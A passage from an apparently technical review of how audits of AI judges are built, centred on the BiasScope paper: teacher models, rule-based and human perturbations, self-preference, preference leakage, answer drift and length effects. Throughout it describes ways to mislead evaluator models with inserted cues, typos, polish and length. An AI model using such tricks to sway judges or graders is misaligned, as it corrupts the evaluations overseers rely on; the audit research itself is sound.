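### What the rise in errors adds

The smaller teacher's average rise of 6.3 points presumably covers only validated biases, as the averages in the main run do. If so, it had to be positive, so only its size is informative, and the fact that it rose is not separate evidence that the biases are real.

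If none of the validated biases had any effect, selection alone would produce an average rise of about 1.2 points, again assuming 90 changed verdicts. The observed rises are five or six times as large, so GPT-OSS-20B's perturbations must have misled the judges systematically.

But some of the rise could come from changes the teacher makes in all its rewrites, such as tidying the layout. A neutral rewrite by the same teacher would have been a better baseline than the originals.

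The larger teacher's results are ambiguous in the same way. For both judges, GPT-OSS-120B raised the error rate about six points more than GPT-OSS-20B did. Lai and colleagues take this to mean that the larger model intervenes more effectively. It may well have written more convincing cues, but it may also have polished the wrong answers more. Either would produce a larger average rise and more validated biases.

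Other explanations for the gap are less plausible. One is that GPT-OSS-120B repaired more of the wrong answers than the smaller teacher did. Even if the judges always preferred a repaired answer, GPT-OSS-120B would have had to repair at least another tenth of the wrong answers to add six points. The paper's check for answer drift does not give separate figures for the GPT-OSS teachers, but a ten-point difference in their repair rates would be surprising.

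The larger teacher must also have done more than make mistakes harder to find. With the larger teacher's perturbations, Qwen2.5-7B picked the wrong answer 56.5% of the time, whereas a judge that could no longer find the mistake would guess and be wrong 50% of the time. Something in the rewritten answers must have made the judge prefer them, whether the target cue or a general improvement in the writing.

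### A third teacher

The main run adds a third teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, for the same two judges. Lai and colleagues do not restate the settings for the comparison of the GPT-OSS models, but the error rates on the original pairs are identical to those in the main run, both overall and by subject, so the results are probably comparable. The table below gives the rise in the error rate in points.

| Judge | Teacher | Validated biases | Coding | Knowledge | Mathematics | Reasoning | Overall |
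|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 29 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-120B | 19 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 27.2 | 6.6 | 12.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 15.4 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 27 | 7.3 | 2.6 | 12.7 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-120B | 19 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 22.7 | 18.4 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 7.2 |

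No single ranking of the three teachers by capability fits both the number of biases and the rise in errors. Qwen2.5-72B revealed by far the most biases, so if stronger teachers reveal more real biases, it should be the strongest by a wide margin. That is hard to believe, since GPT-OSS-120B is almost a year newer and does better on most reasoning tests. Qwen2.5-72B also raised Qwen2.5-7B's errors the least, even less than GPT-OSS-20B did.

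Qwen2.5-72B may have produced longer lists because it merged fewer duplicates. In a separate run for Qwen2.5-7B, probably with the same teacher, Lai and colleagues started the search from five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes. The resulting list separates "completeness bias", "complexity bias" and "richness bias", though each is defined as a preference for more detailed text. A teacher that recognised these as one bias would do a better job and produce a shorter list. Greater capability can therefore lengthen the list if it mainly helps the teacher find biases, or shorten it if it mainly helps the teacher merge them.

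The teacher also affects which subjects a judge appears vulnerable in. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the error rate on reasoning problems rose by 1.7 points when Qwen2.5-72B was the teacher and by 18.4 points when GPT-OSS-120B was. In coding, Qwen2.5-72B had the larger effect. The judge and the questions were the same, so apart from chance, the differences must come from which biases the teachers found or how they wrote the perturbations. An auditor who used only Qwen2.5-72B would have reported that this judge's verdicts on reasoning problems are hard to change.

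The weaker GPT-OSS model had the larger effect in one case, raising LLaMA-3.1-8B's error rate in coding by 15.4 points, compared with 12.5 for the larger model. A weaker teacher could produce this pattern by adding spurious biases, for example by garbling code so that its faults are harder to see. But the difference amounts to only about two of JudgeBench's 73 coding pairs, and the pattern does not recur with Qwen2.5-7B.

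Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B belong to the same family, and a judge may favour text written by a related model. Lai and colleagues argue that their method avoids this problem because the teacher analyses mistakes and does not state its own preferences, but the teacher also writes the text that the judge reads. The figures show no obvious favouritism in this case, since the related teacher raised the judge's error rate the least.

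### How much the counts vary for other reasons

Lai and colleagues report one result for each combination of teacher and judge, without uncertainty intervals or repeated runs. As a rough check, we can assume that each validated bias for LLaMA-3.1-8B was an independent event, equally likely with either GPT-OSS teacher. A split at least as uneven as 19 to 9 would then have a probability of about 9%. Results probably vary more between runs than this calculation assumes, because the biases that pass in one round influence the next round.

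For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between 19 and 17 validated biases is no larger than the effect of minor changes to the procedure. When Lai and colleagues merged the biases in every round but tested them only at the end, the count fell from 27 to 21, while the average error rate on perturbed pairs barely changed, from 48.1% to 48.2%. Leaving out the step in which the judge explains its mistakes again reduced the count by two, as much as switching from the larger to the smaller GPT-OSS teacher did.

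More runs would make the numbers more reliable, but the comparison would still cover only two models from one developer. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B probably share many writing habits. If both add a confident summary to every answer, for example, the habit raises the error rate with either teacher, and comparing them cannot reveal it. The comparison therefore tests whether the weaker model contaminates the results more than the stronger one, but it cannot measure the contamination they share.

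The experiment also relies on the smaller model being worse at writing perturbations. This is likely, but Lai and colleagues do not measure how well either teacher writes them.

### Two other checks in the BiasScope paper

Lai and colleagues offer further evidence that the biases are genuine. To check the effect of length, they perturbed answers from RewardBench and then cut them back to about their original length. LLaMA-3.1-8B's error rate was 24.9% on the original pairs, 46.4% on the perturbed pairs and 27.9% after shortening. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%.

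The paper stresses that the error rate stayed above its original level, so length cannot be the whole explanation. But cutting off the ends of answers removed 86% of the rise for one judge and 93% for the other. Some of this reduction is a side effect of the method, because the cut can also remove the cue or the conclusion. Even so, length may have contributed a good deal to the rise.

The perturbed answers were nearly a third longer than the originals. If GPT-OSS-120B tends to write longer answers than GPT-OSS-20B, some of its greater effect could come from the judges' preference for length. That preference is a real bias, but the audit would attribute its effect to 19 other biases. The paper does not give the length of the perturbed answers for each teacher.

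The other check uses the perturbations for training. Lai and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite the worse answers in UltraFeedback, a set of answer pairs, so that they carried the biases from the main run. They then trained two judges to prefer the better answers. Training on the modified pairs lowered Mistral-7B's error rate on RewardBench from 14.3% to 13.3%, while training on the unmodified pairs raised it to 20.6%. LLaMA-3.1-8B's error rate fell from 21.5% to 20.3% with the modified pairs and rose to 23.2% with the unmodified ones.

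The result is encouraging because, if the perturbations contained only quirks of Qwen2.5-72B, learning to reject them should not help much on RewardBench, whose test answers came from elsewhere. However, RewardBench is not an entirely independent test, since the search had used it to find the biases. More importantly, a judge that learns to reject polished wrong answers may simply learn to give polish less weight. That would be useful, but it would not show that the judge had each of the biases on the teacher's list. Training on neutral rewrites would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

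### What the comparison rules out

GPT-OSS-20B's list of biases was much shorter than the larger teacher's for LLaMA-3.1-8B and about the same length for Qwen2.5-7B. For these two judges, it is therefore unlikely that the weaker teacher introduced so many faults that nearly every candidate passed and the auditor got a long list of mostly imaginary biases, which is the most worrying version of the hypothesis. If the weaker teacher did add more spurious biases, it also missed at least as many others that the larger teacher found.

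The results are also evidence against the idea that a weaker teacher's perturbations are too poor to have any effect. Rises of six or seven points are much larger than selection and chance would produce under any reasonable assumption about how many verdicts rewriting changes. Even if rewriting changed 30% of verdicts, selecting among purely chance results would give an average rise of less than two points.

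For an auditor limited to a small teacher, missing real biases may be a more immediate risk than adding spurious ones. GPT-OSS-20B validated nine biases for LLaMA-3.1-8B, while the other two teachers validated 19 and 29. Some of the additional biases are probably duplicates or products of the teachers' writing, but unless nearly all of them are, the smaller teacher's list is incomplete.

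## Choosing what writes the perturbations: models, rules or people

Perturbations can come from a fixed rule or a person instead of a language model, small or large. Either would avoid some of a model's faults, but rules can produce only simple cues, people are slow, and both have faults of their own.

### Rules and templates

A rule is a short program that makes the same kind of change to every answer, such as adding "GPT-4:" at the start. A template is a rule with blanks to fill, such as a citation whose author and title the program takes from a list. Neither changes the rest of the answer, so neither can polish the writing or repair mistakes. Anyone who has the program and its random seed can reproduce the texts exactly.

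Rules are limited to cues that don't depend on what the answer says, such as labels, citations, claims of popularity, typos or bold type.

A rule may also test only one version of the cue. If a template adds the same fake citation to 620 answers, the auditor learns only how the judge reacts to that citation. The judge might ignore it and still be influenced by a different one. To detect this, the auditor would need more templates rather than more answer pairs.

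Ryu and colleagues ran a check of this kind. One of their rules made texts informal, partly by ending sentences with fillers such as "lol" and "idk". A variant of the rule instead used particles from other varieties of English, such as "lah" and "yaar". The most sensitive judge changed 10.6% of its verdicts with the fillers and 12.0% with the particles. The difference was even smaller for the other judges, so the choice of words mattered little.

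Their experiment mainly tested how surface noise affects measurements of social bias. Unlike the judges in BiasScope, these judges looked for bias in another model's answers. In one item, two employees work a double shift and one is exhausted by noon. The question is who lacked the stamina. Llama-3.1-8B answered 3,822 such items, built from 42 questions and 91 pairs of names. If a judge decided that an answer pointed to either person, the verdict counted as bias.

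Fixed rules added five kinds of noise: typos, informal spelling, missing punctuation and capitals, a combination of these three, and the variant just described. The table shows some of the results at the intensity the paper describes as realistic.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed without punctuation (%) | Verdicts that changed with typos (%) | Neutral to biased, with typos | Biased to neutral, with typos |
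|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | 10.7 | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5 | 4.0 | 112 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 30 | 24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 31 | 9 |

The imbalance in the last two columns could be due to chance for GPT-5.4 but not for the other three judges. With all the noise combined, Llama-3.1-8B added more biased verdicts than it dropped on 41 of the 42 questions, with a tie on the other, so a few odd questions don't explain the imbalance either. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to take in the whole text to reach a neutral verdict but can take a side based on one legible fragment.

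Surface noise alone can therefore create a measured bias. Someone comparing tidy answers from one model with untidy answers from another could conclude that the second model is more prejudiced, when only the spelling differs. An audit of a judge could go wrong similarly if a weak generator writes untidy perturbations.

The effect probably isn't as large in BiasScope. The typo rule altered more than a quarter of the words, and even small language models rarely misspell close to that many. The missing punctuation is closer to what an error-prone generator might produce, and it changed fewer verdicts. BiasScope's judges also have no neutral option to switch away from. But the lopsided results cast doubt on the estimate that a useless candidate bias passes BiasScope's test nearly half the time, because that estimate assumes that changes in the two directions are equally likely.

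The experiment also shows that a rule's intensity setting is a poor measure of how much text the rule changes. At the same intensity, the punctuation rule altered 16% of the words and symbols, while the combined rules altered 47%. An auditor comparing two rule-based cues should count the actual changes.

Some rule-based tools search for changes that fool a particular model. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, used two of them against a small model trained to predict those preferences. Misspellings changed the model's prediction in 25% of test cases, and synonyms in 15.6%. These figures show that an edit that changes the prediction often exists, but not how often an ordinary edit would change it. These tools are useful for stress tests, but they lack the main advantage of other rules, which is that they don't depend on any model.

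### Letting a model fill in a template

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) combines a rule with a language model to test judges that evaluate answers based on source passages. The model picks one fact the answer depends on, chooses a type of change from a fixed menu, and rewrites every passage that mentions the fact. It must list the old and new values separately, which makes the change easy to check, and a validation step removes unsuitable rewrites.

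An audit of a judge's biases could restrict the model further by having it write only the cue, such as a fake citation, which a program would then insert. The model could tailor the citation to a question about channel capacity, for example, which a fixed template cannot do, and the original answer's text would stay unchanged. This would work for most cues that fit in a sentence or two, but not for tone, which runs through the whole text.

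### People

A person can write almost any cue and may notice when a change would accidentally correct a mistake, but researchers tend to have people check perturbations rather than write them. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to write the altered answers. The researchers read a quarter of the answers in each category and revised the model's instructions until they were satisfied.

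Audits probably use models instead of people to write perturbations mainly because the work would take people too long. At ten minutes per answer, a person would need more than 100 hours to rewrite the 620 answers for one of BiasScope's candidate biases. The 48 biases validated for the smallest judge would take almost 5,000 hours, not counting the candidates that failed.

Even checking perturbations takes a lot of work. Lai and colleagues had four researchers check 1,341 perturbed pairs for JudgeBench-Pro, and at least two of them had to confirm each pair. People could realistically write the perturbations for an audit of one or two cues with perhaps 100 pairs, but an audit that small can detect only large biases.

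Human writing can also distort the result. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between comparable items, one described by a person and the other by a model. The language models chose the model-described item more often than people did. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the five models tested chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

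Suppose a person rewrites the wrong answer in a JudgeBench pair and leaves the right answer as GPT-4o wrote it. The judge may reject the rewritten answer because it reads like human prose, and the audit would then understate the bias. This effect should be smaller than for product descriptions, because an editor who changes a few phrases leaves most of the model's prose in place, and the judge is supposed to look for the correct answer rather than the most appealing one. If the same person rewrote both answers, the problem would largely disappear.

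### Small and large models

An auditor will usually need a language model to change the tone or reasoning of hundreds of answers. A larger model should write stronger cues and damage the answers less, but it may also polish or repair them more.

Data from Laurito and colleagues help show how much the quality of a generator's prose could matter. The same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them and the human versions. They chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions only 55% to 76% of the time, depending on which model was choosing, which was clearly less often than they chose GPT-4's. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 was told to add a particular cue. Every model seems simply to have favored the stronger model's text.

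This makes it more plausible that general appeal explains part of the difference between the two GPT-OSS teachers in BiasScope. The evidence is only indirect, though, because a product description is meant to be appealing.

### Self-preference

If the judge under audit also writes the perturbations, it could rate the rewritten wrong answers more favourably whatever the target cue is. The cause would be self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over equally good answers from other models.

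To measure self-preference, researchers have to separate it from quality, since a good model may be right to prefer its own answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three strong models that were not under test. They defined self-preference as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate those answers got from the majority verdicts. When the judges compared their own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, self-preference was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

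The first figure probably reflects the judge's ability more than self-preference. A judge that picked at random would choose its own answers half the time. If those answers deserved to win only 8% of the comparisons, the judge would appear to favour itself by 42 percentage points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected measurements of self-preference for the judge's uncertainty. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative, and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own answer. They then replaced that answer with a similarly bad one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference. In 37,448 comparisons based on four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference originally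 measured.

The remaining effect varied a lot between models. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B was 10.3 points more likely to choose its own bad answer than another model's, Qwen2.5-72B was 19.3 points more likely, and Llama-3.1-8B was 0.3 points more likely. An auditor should therefore avoid having a judge write the perturbations used to audit it, though the effect may be small for some judges.

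### Preference for related models

In BiasScope's main run, no judge evaluated its own rewrites, but some evaluated rewrites by a model from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharing a family affects judgments. Models from four families compared answers from all four, and no model judged its own text. To control for answer quality, the study compared how different judges treated the same family's answers.

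All four model families received more support from a related judge than from the other judges. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma 2, 7.6 each for Qwen2.5 and Yi 1.5, and 3.4 for Llama 3.1. The two Qwen models were the 72-billion-parameter version, which BiasScope used as its main teacher, and the 7-billion-parameter version, which it used as one of its judges.

Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. On average, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to the judges in text from their own model family. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the estimated effect fell by 61%.

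Other studies disagree about how common such preferences are:

- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight anonymous answers to medical questions. They placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than unrelated judges did. That average includes each judge's own answers, so it does not isolate the effect of the family.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human raters and found no family preference for Qwen3, Llama or Sarvam. The largest estimate was 0.035 standard deviations, in the direction of disfavouring the judge's own family.
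- Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, found that models favoured their own descriptions by only 1.9 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not favour each other's text either.

A related generator could therefore add several points to the measured bias, or none. Several points would be a lot in an audit like BiasScope, where the average rise for a judge ranged from 4.5 to 10.8 points.

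### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour text from a model trained on the output of a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "student" models against each other.

For two large models *i* and *j*, let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*, and let $\bar{w}_i$ be the average of $w_{ii}$ and $w_{ij}$. Define $\bar{w}_j$ in the same way for the student of model *j*. The preference leakage score is

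$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar{w}_i}{\bar{w}_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-\bar{w}_j}{\bar{w}_j}\right).$$

If each judge gave its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the leakage score would be 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the average score over two benchmarks was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, but −0.1% for the pair GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Leakage therefore depends heavily on which models the auditor compares.

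It also depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relationship | Preference leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6 |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3 |
| Same family and series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

Judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so asking a judge whether a text looks familiar would not reveal the problem. But a small classifier trained to identify which student wrote each answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain identifying patterns.

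Many of these patterns are stylistic. When Li and colleagues had another model neutralise the style of the students' answers, the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. They had to use Gemini 2.0 as a judge in this test because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. A generator that is available only through a company's servers can also be withdrawn, and then nobody can repeat the audit exactly. Auditors can avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights.

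Chen and colleagues found a similar result for self-preference. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same attractive style, the measured self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction training, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. An audit that rewrites only the wrong answer instead gives the two answers different styles, and a judge related to the generator may prefer the rewritten one.

### Judges that learned from another model

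A judge and a generator can be related even when their names don't show it. Many specialised judges are small open models trained on a stronger model's verdicts and explanations. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that such judges can also learn to favour the stronger model's answers. They call this teacher preference bias. Their "teacher" is the model that supplied the training verdicts, not the one that writes the perturbations.

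Researchers trained two copies of Mistral-7B on the same answer pairs, one with GPT-4's verdicts and explanations and the other with GPT-3.5's. They tested both on OffsetBias, a set of pairs in which GPT-4 wrote a deliberately flawed answer, for instance one with omissions or factual errors, and other models wrote the better answer.

| Judge | Correct verdicts on OffsetBias (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B without this training | 32.2 |
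| Trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts | 26.9 |
| Trained on GPT-4's verdicts | 18.2 |

The judge that learned from GPT-4 did slightly better than the other trained judge on ordinary tests of agreement with people, so a general lack of ability does not explain its low score here. It still did worse when both judges learned only from pairs on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached the same verdict, so the explanations alone can apparently pass on some of the preference.

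OffsetBias resembles an audit that uses GPT-4 as the generator. Someone who tested the judges only on this set would conclude that training on data from GPT-4 had made one of them much easier to mislead. But part of the difference may be a preference for GPT-4's writing, and testing the judges on the same flaws written by an unrelated model would help to distinguish the two. An auditor should therefore find out which models supplied the judge's training data before choosing a generator, although developers often don't publish this.

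### Does BiasScope avoid preference leakage?

Lai and colleagues argue that the teacher only analyses mistakes. This is a fair point about the step in which the teacher names biases, because no judge scores its explanations.

It doesn't cover the rewritten answers. Li and colleagues define leakage as coming from a judge's preference for features of a related model's text, so it doesn't matter whether that model also makes judgments. The connection is even more direct in BiasScope than in the experiments with students, because the judge reads the related model's own writing.

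In the main run, four of the seven judges were Qwen models like the teacher, three of them from the same Qwen2.5 series. If these judges favoured the teacher's style, part of their measured bias would come from the choice of teacher.

The results show no sign of this. The error rate rose by an average of 6.3 points for the Qwen judges and 7.8 points for the other three. Of the three teachers that Lai and colleagues tried, the related one also raised Qwen2.5-7B's error rate the least, although it raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's almost as much as GPT-OSS-120B did.

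A family preference could still be present, because the teachers also found different biases and may have written cues of different strength. Separating these effects would require a dedicated experiment. Such preferences may also be weaker on JudgeBench than on open-ended questions, since Li and colleagues found the least leakage in questions with a definite answer, such as mathematical ones. So Lai and colleagues may be right that leakage had little effect on their results, but their argument doesn't establish it.

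Self-preference can still distort the audit when the generator is unrelated to the judge, because the judge may be related to the model that wrote the untouched answer. If GPT-4o judges a JudgeBench pair that it wrote, and Qwen has rewritten the wrong answer, only the right answer is still in GPT-4o's words. Self-preference would then favor the right answer and make GPT-4o look less biased than it is.

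### Matching the generator to the cue

A rule is usually the best choice when it can write the cue, because it leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. If the cue has to suit the topic but fits in a sentence or two, a model can fill in a template. A full rewrite makes sense only for cues that run through the whole text, and it needs the most controls. One such control is a neutral rewrite, in which the same generator rewrites the answer but is told not to change any cues.

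| Generator | Cues it can write | Likely fault | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or template | Labels, citations, claims of popularity, typos, formatting | The result depends on one wording, or the cue looks out of place | Several templates, and a harmless insertion of the same length |
| Model that fills in a template | Citations or endorsements that suit the topic | The inserted text adds real information or draws attention to the mistake | A neutral sentence by the same model in the same place |
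| Person | Almost any cue, but in few answers | The text reads like human prose, or shows one writer's habits | The same person rewrites both answers, and a second writer repeats a sample |
| Small model | Tone and emphasis, but subtle cues less reliably | Weak cues, lost content, untidy text | Neutral rewrites, and a measurement of cue strength |
| Large model | Most cues, including changes to the reasoning | Polish and repairs | Neutral rewrites, and a check that wrong answers are still wrong |
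| Model related to the judge | Depends on its size | The judge prefers its style | The same cue written by an unrelated model |

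## Checking the perturbed texts before the judge sees them

Some of a generator's faults are visible in the texts, so an auditor can look for them before running the judge. It's best to do this first because an auditor who already knows which texts changed a verdict will be tempted to read those more closely. The auditor needs to check whether the target cue is present, whether the wrong answer is still wrong, and what else changed. It also helps to know whether a reader who doesn't know which text is the rewrite would find one of them better.

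### Is the target cue there?

A simple test is to show a reader the original and the rewrite in random order and ask which has more of the cue. Readers who see no difference have to guess, and half their guesses will be right. Suppose a share *a* of the rewrites contains the cue and readers always notice it. The share of correct picks is then

$$p = a + \frac{1-a}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad a = 2p - 1.$$

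If readers pick the rewrite 90% of the time, only about 80% of the rewrites contain a visible cue.

BiasScope has no such check, but JudgeBiasBench does. This benchmark of 12 biases comes from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (March 2026). Two doctoral students looked at 100 rewrites by Gemini 2.0 Flash and found the intended cue in 95. They also found it in 87 of 100 answers that GPT-4o had written for a training set. The lowest rate was for concreteness, meaning specific-looking details, which GPT-4o included in 10 of 14 cases. Gemini edited existing answers while GPT-4o wrote new wrong ones, so these figures don't show that Gemini is better at adding cues.

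If 87% of the texts contain the cue in full and the rest lack it entirely, a true effect of 6 points will appear as 5.2.

The reader also needs the right description of the cue. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), Xu and colleagues test whether a judge reacts to sentiment. They create the positive version by asking a language model to add objective, scholarly terms. In their example, a plain sentence about moss and trees became one about things "taxonomically associated with a forest biome". A reader would probably call this more formal but not more positive. If a judge raised its score, the audit would report a sentiment bias, though the judge may only be responding to academic vocabulary.

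A yes-or-no check doesn't distinguish a faint cue from an exaggerated one, so the auditor should also have readers rate how strong the cue is. Neither measure detects other changes the teacher model made when adding the cue.

### Is the wrong answer still wrong?

If the final answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, a program can extract it and compare it with the original. BiasScope's prompt requires the final answer to stay the same word for word, so this check would work for most of its texts outside coding.

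Lai and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, check whether the rewritten wrong answers in three randomly chosen perturbed datasets now matched the right ones. It found a match in 157 of 1,838 perturbed pairs (8.5%), compared with 40 of 610 original pairs (6.6%). They conclude that the rewriting corrected fewer than 2% of the answers.

The 6.6% is surprising because every original pair should contain one right and one wrong answer. Either the checker made mistakes or some of JudgeBench's labels are wrong. The paper says that GPT-OSS-120B "correctly evaluated approximately 99% of the samples", but this may only mean that it returned a usable verdict for them. The two totals add up to 2,448, which is about 99% of the 2,480 pairs in the four datasets (620 in each).

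We can correct the estimate for the checker's mistakes. Let *q* be the share of rewrites in which it reports a match, *f* the share of false alarms among answers that are still wrong, and *h* the share of real matches that it detects. The true share of corrected answers is

$$d = \frac{q-f}{h-f}.$$

If all 40 matches in the original pairs were false alarms, *f* is 6.6%. The estimated share of answers that had become right is then 2.4% if the checker detects 90% of real matches, and 4.6% if it detects only half.

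If we treat the pairs as independent, the difference between 8.5% and 6.6% has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 4.3 points. Even if 4.3% of the answers had become right and the judge always chose them, a 40% error rate would rise by only 2.6 points. The average rise in the main run was 6.9 points, so answer drift still can't explain most of it.

The check compares the rewritten answer with the right one, but two correct programs can look quite different, so it could miss a repaired program. Running the program on test cases would be more reliable. The check also doesn't cover the reasoning. A generator could fix the faulty step in the channel-capacity answer and still end with 0.7925, as instructed. The final answer would pass the check, but the text would contradict itself, and the judge might reject it for that reason. To catch this, someone has to read the steps in at least a sample of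 the answers.

### Corrected answers pile up among the judge's mistakes

Answer drift that is rare overall can still be common among the pairs that a judge gets wrong. The construction of JudgeBench-Pro, the harder benchmark by Lai and colleagues, illustrates this.

Rewriting each of JudgeBench's 620 wrong answers with ten different biases gave 6,200 pairs. Qwen3-32B misjudged 1,341 of these pairs in both answer orders. Researchers checked those pairs, consulting three strong language models for code and open-ended questions. They removed 163 pairs (12.2%) because the two answers agreed, leaving 1,178.

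The concentration occurs because the filter drops a pair when the judge correctly rejects a wrong answer. When both answers are right, the judge has no reason to reject the rewritten one, so the pair is more likely to survive as a supposed mistake.

Suppose Qwen3-32B chose the rewritten answer in both orders for half of the pairs with matching answers. The 6,200 pairs would then have included 326 of these, or 5.3%, and the filter would have more than doubled their share. A better filter model would raise their share further. If the better model had misjudged only 5% of the remaining pairs, more than a third of its apparent mistakes would have been pairs with matching answers.

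The 163 pairs alone are 2.6% of the 6,200, more than the 2% from the earlier check. The ten biases used here may have led to more corrections, or some of the answers may have matched before the rewriting.

BiasScope's search has the same problem at an earlier stage. It keeps the pairs that the judge got wrong and has the teacher explain the errors, but it doesn't remove pairs in which both answers are right. The teacher may then invent a bias to explain a verdict that wasn't a mistake. The later test on JudgeBench uses all 620 pairs, not just those the judge got wrong, so it doesn't concentrate drift.

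The researchers also tried to confirm that bias had caused each of Qwen3-32B's mistakes. This is hard to establish from the rewritten pair alone, since the model may also have chosen the wrong answer before the rewriting. In their published procedure, they don't mention excluding pairs that the model had already judged wrongly.

### What else did the generator change?

A short program can measure most surface changes, such as the number of words, headings, list items and spelling mistakes. Two general measures are also useful, both of which appear in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026). Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens (words or word fragments) $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it is

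$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

Lower perplexity means more predictable text. It makes sense to calculate perplexity with the judge itself if its probabilities are available, because Awuni and colleagues found that predictability explained much of judges' preference for related models.

Two generators can have similar success rates but differ widely in how much of the text they change. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change. On one dataset, three models succeeded in 89% to 100% of cases, but their normalised edit distances ranged from 14 to 61.

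Edit distance is a poor measure of changes in meaning, though. Deleting the word "not" changes one token but can reverse a sentence's meaning, while turning a paragraph into a list changes many tokens and may leave the content intact. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* describes a case from the construction of its training set where a formatting edit greatly changed the content. The user's message was "I want to argue with you", and the worse reply was supposed to get more attractive formatting. Instead, it became a well-organised and informative guide to productive debate, which was better than the reply that should have won. GPT-4o caught the problem when it checked the training set, but a program that counted headings would have found only that the formatting had changed as planned.

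#### The length test in BiasScope

Lai and colleagues ran their length test on RewardBench because shortening JudgeBench's answers might have disturbed the judgments too much. Besides the rewrites with various biases, they made a set meant only to be longer, then shortened both sets to roughly the original length.

| Version of the worse answer | LLaMA-3.1-8B: error (%) | Length (tokens) | Mistral-7B: error (%) | Length (tokens) |
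|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9 | 183 | 34.7 | 210 |
| Rewritten with various biases | 46.4 | 241 | 54.7 | 276 |
| The same, cut | 27.9 | 170 | 36.1 | 196 |
| Rewritten to be longer | 58.5 | 375 | 65.7 | 426 |
| The same, cut | 24.6 | 175 | 29.9 | 199 |

After the cut, the rise was only 3.0 points for LLaMA and 1.4 points for Mistral. Length may have caused most of the original rise. The longer rewrites misled both judges even more than the rewrites with various biases did, which supports this explanation.

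But the cut took away about 29% of each text, so it may also have removed many of the cues. An answer that stops in the middle also looks worse for reasons unrelated to its length.

The texts in the last row had no intended cue except length, so cutting them should have returned the error rate to its original level if the cut did no other damage. For LLaMA, it nearly returned to that level. For Mistral, it ended 4.8 points below, which suggests that unfinished answers were easier to reject. The remaining 1.4 points therefore probably understate the effect of the cues on Mistral. It is unclear by how much, because the longer rewrites lost more than half their text and may have been damaged more by the cut.

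The last row can't show how many cues disappeared from the other rewrites, but the auditor could find out by repeating the cue check on the shortened texts. Cutting the last 29% off the original answers would show how much a missing ending matters by itself.

A gentler method is to keep only the rewrites that are already within, say, 5% of the original length. This avoids editing any text, but the remaining answers may not be typical. In JudgeBench-Pro, the rewritten answers averaged 488 tokens and the originals 450, so a close match in length is possible.

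Lai and colleagues don't give separate results for the two GPT-OSS teachers on this test or on their check for answer drift, so we can't tell which teacher made more of these changes.

### Would a blind reader notice a difference in quality?

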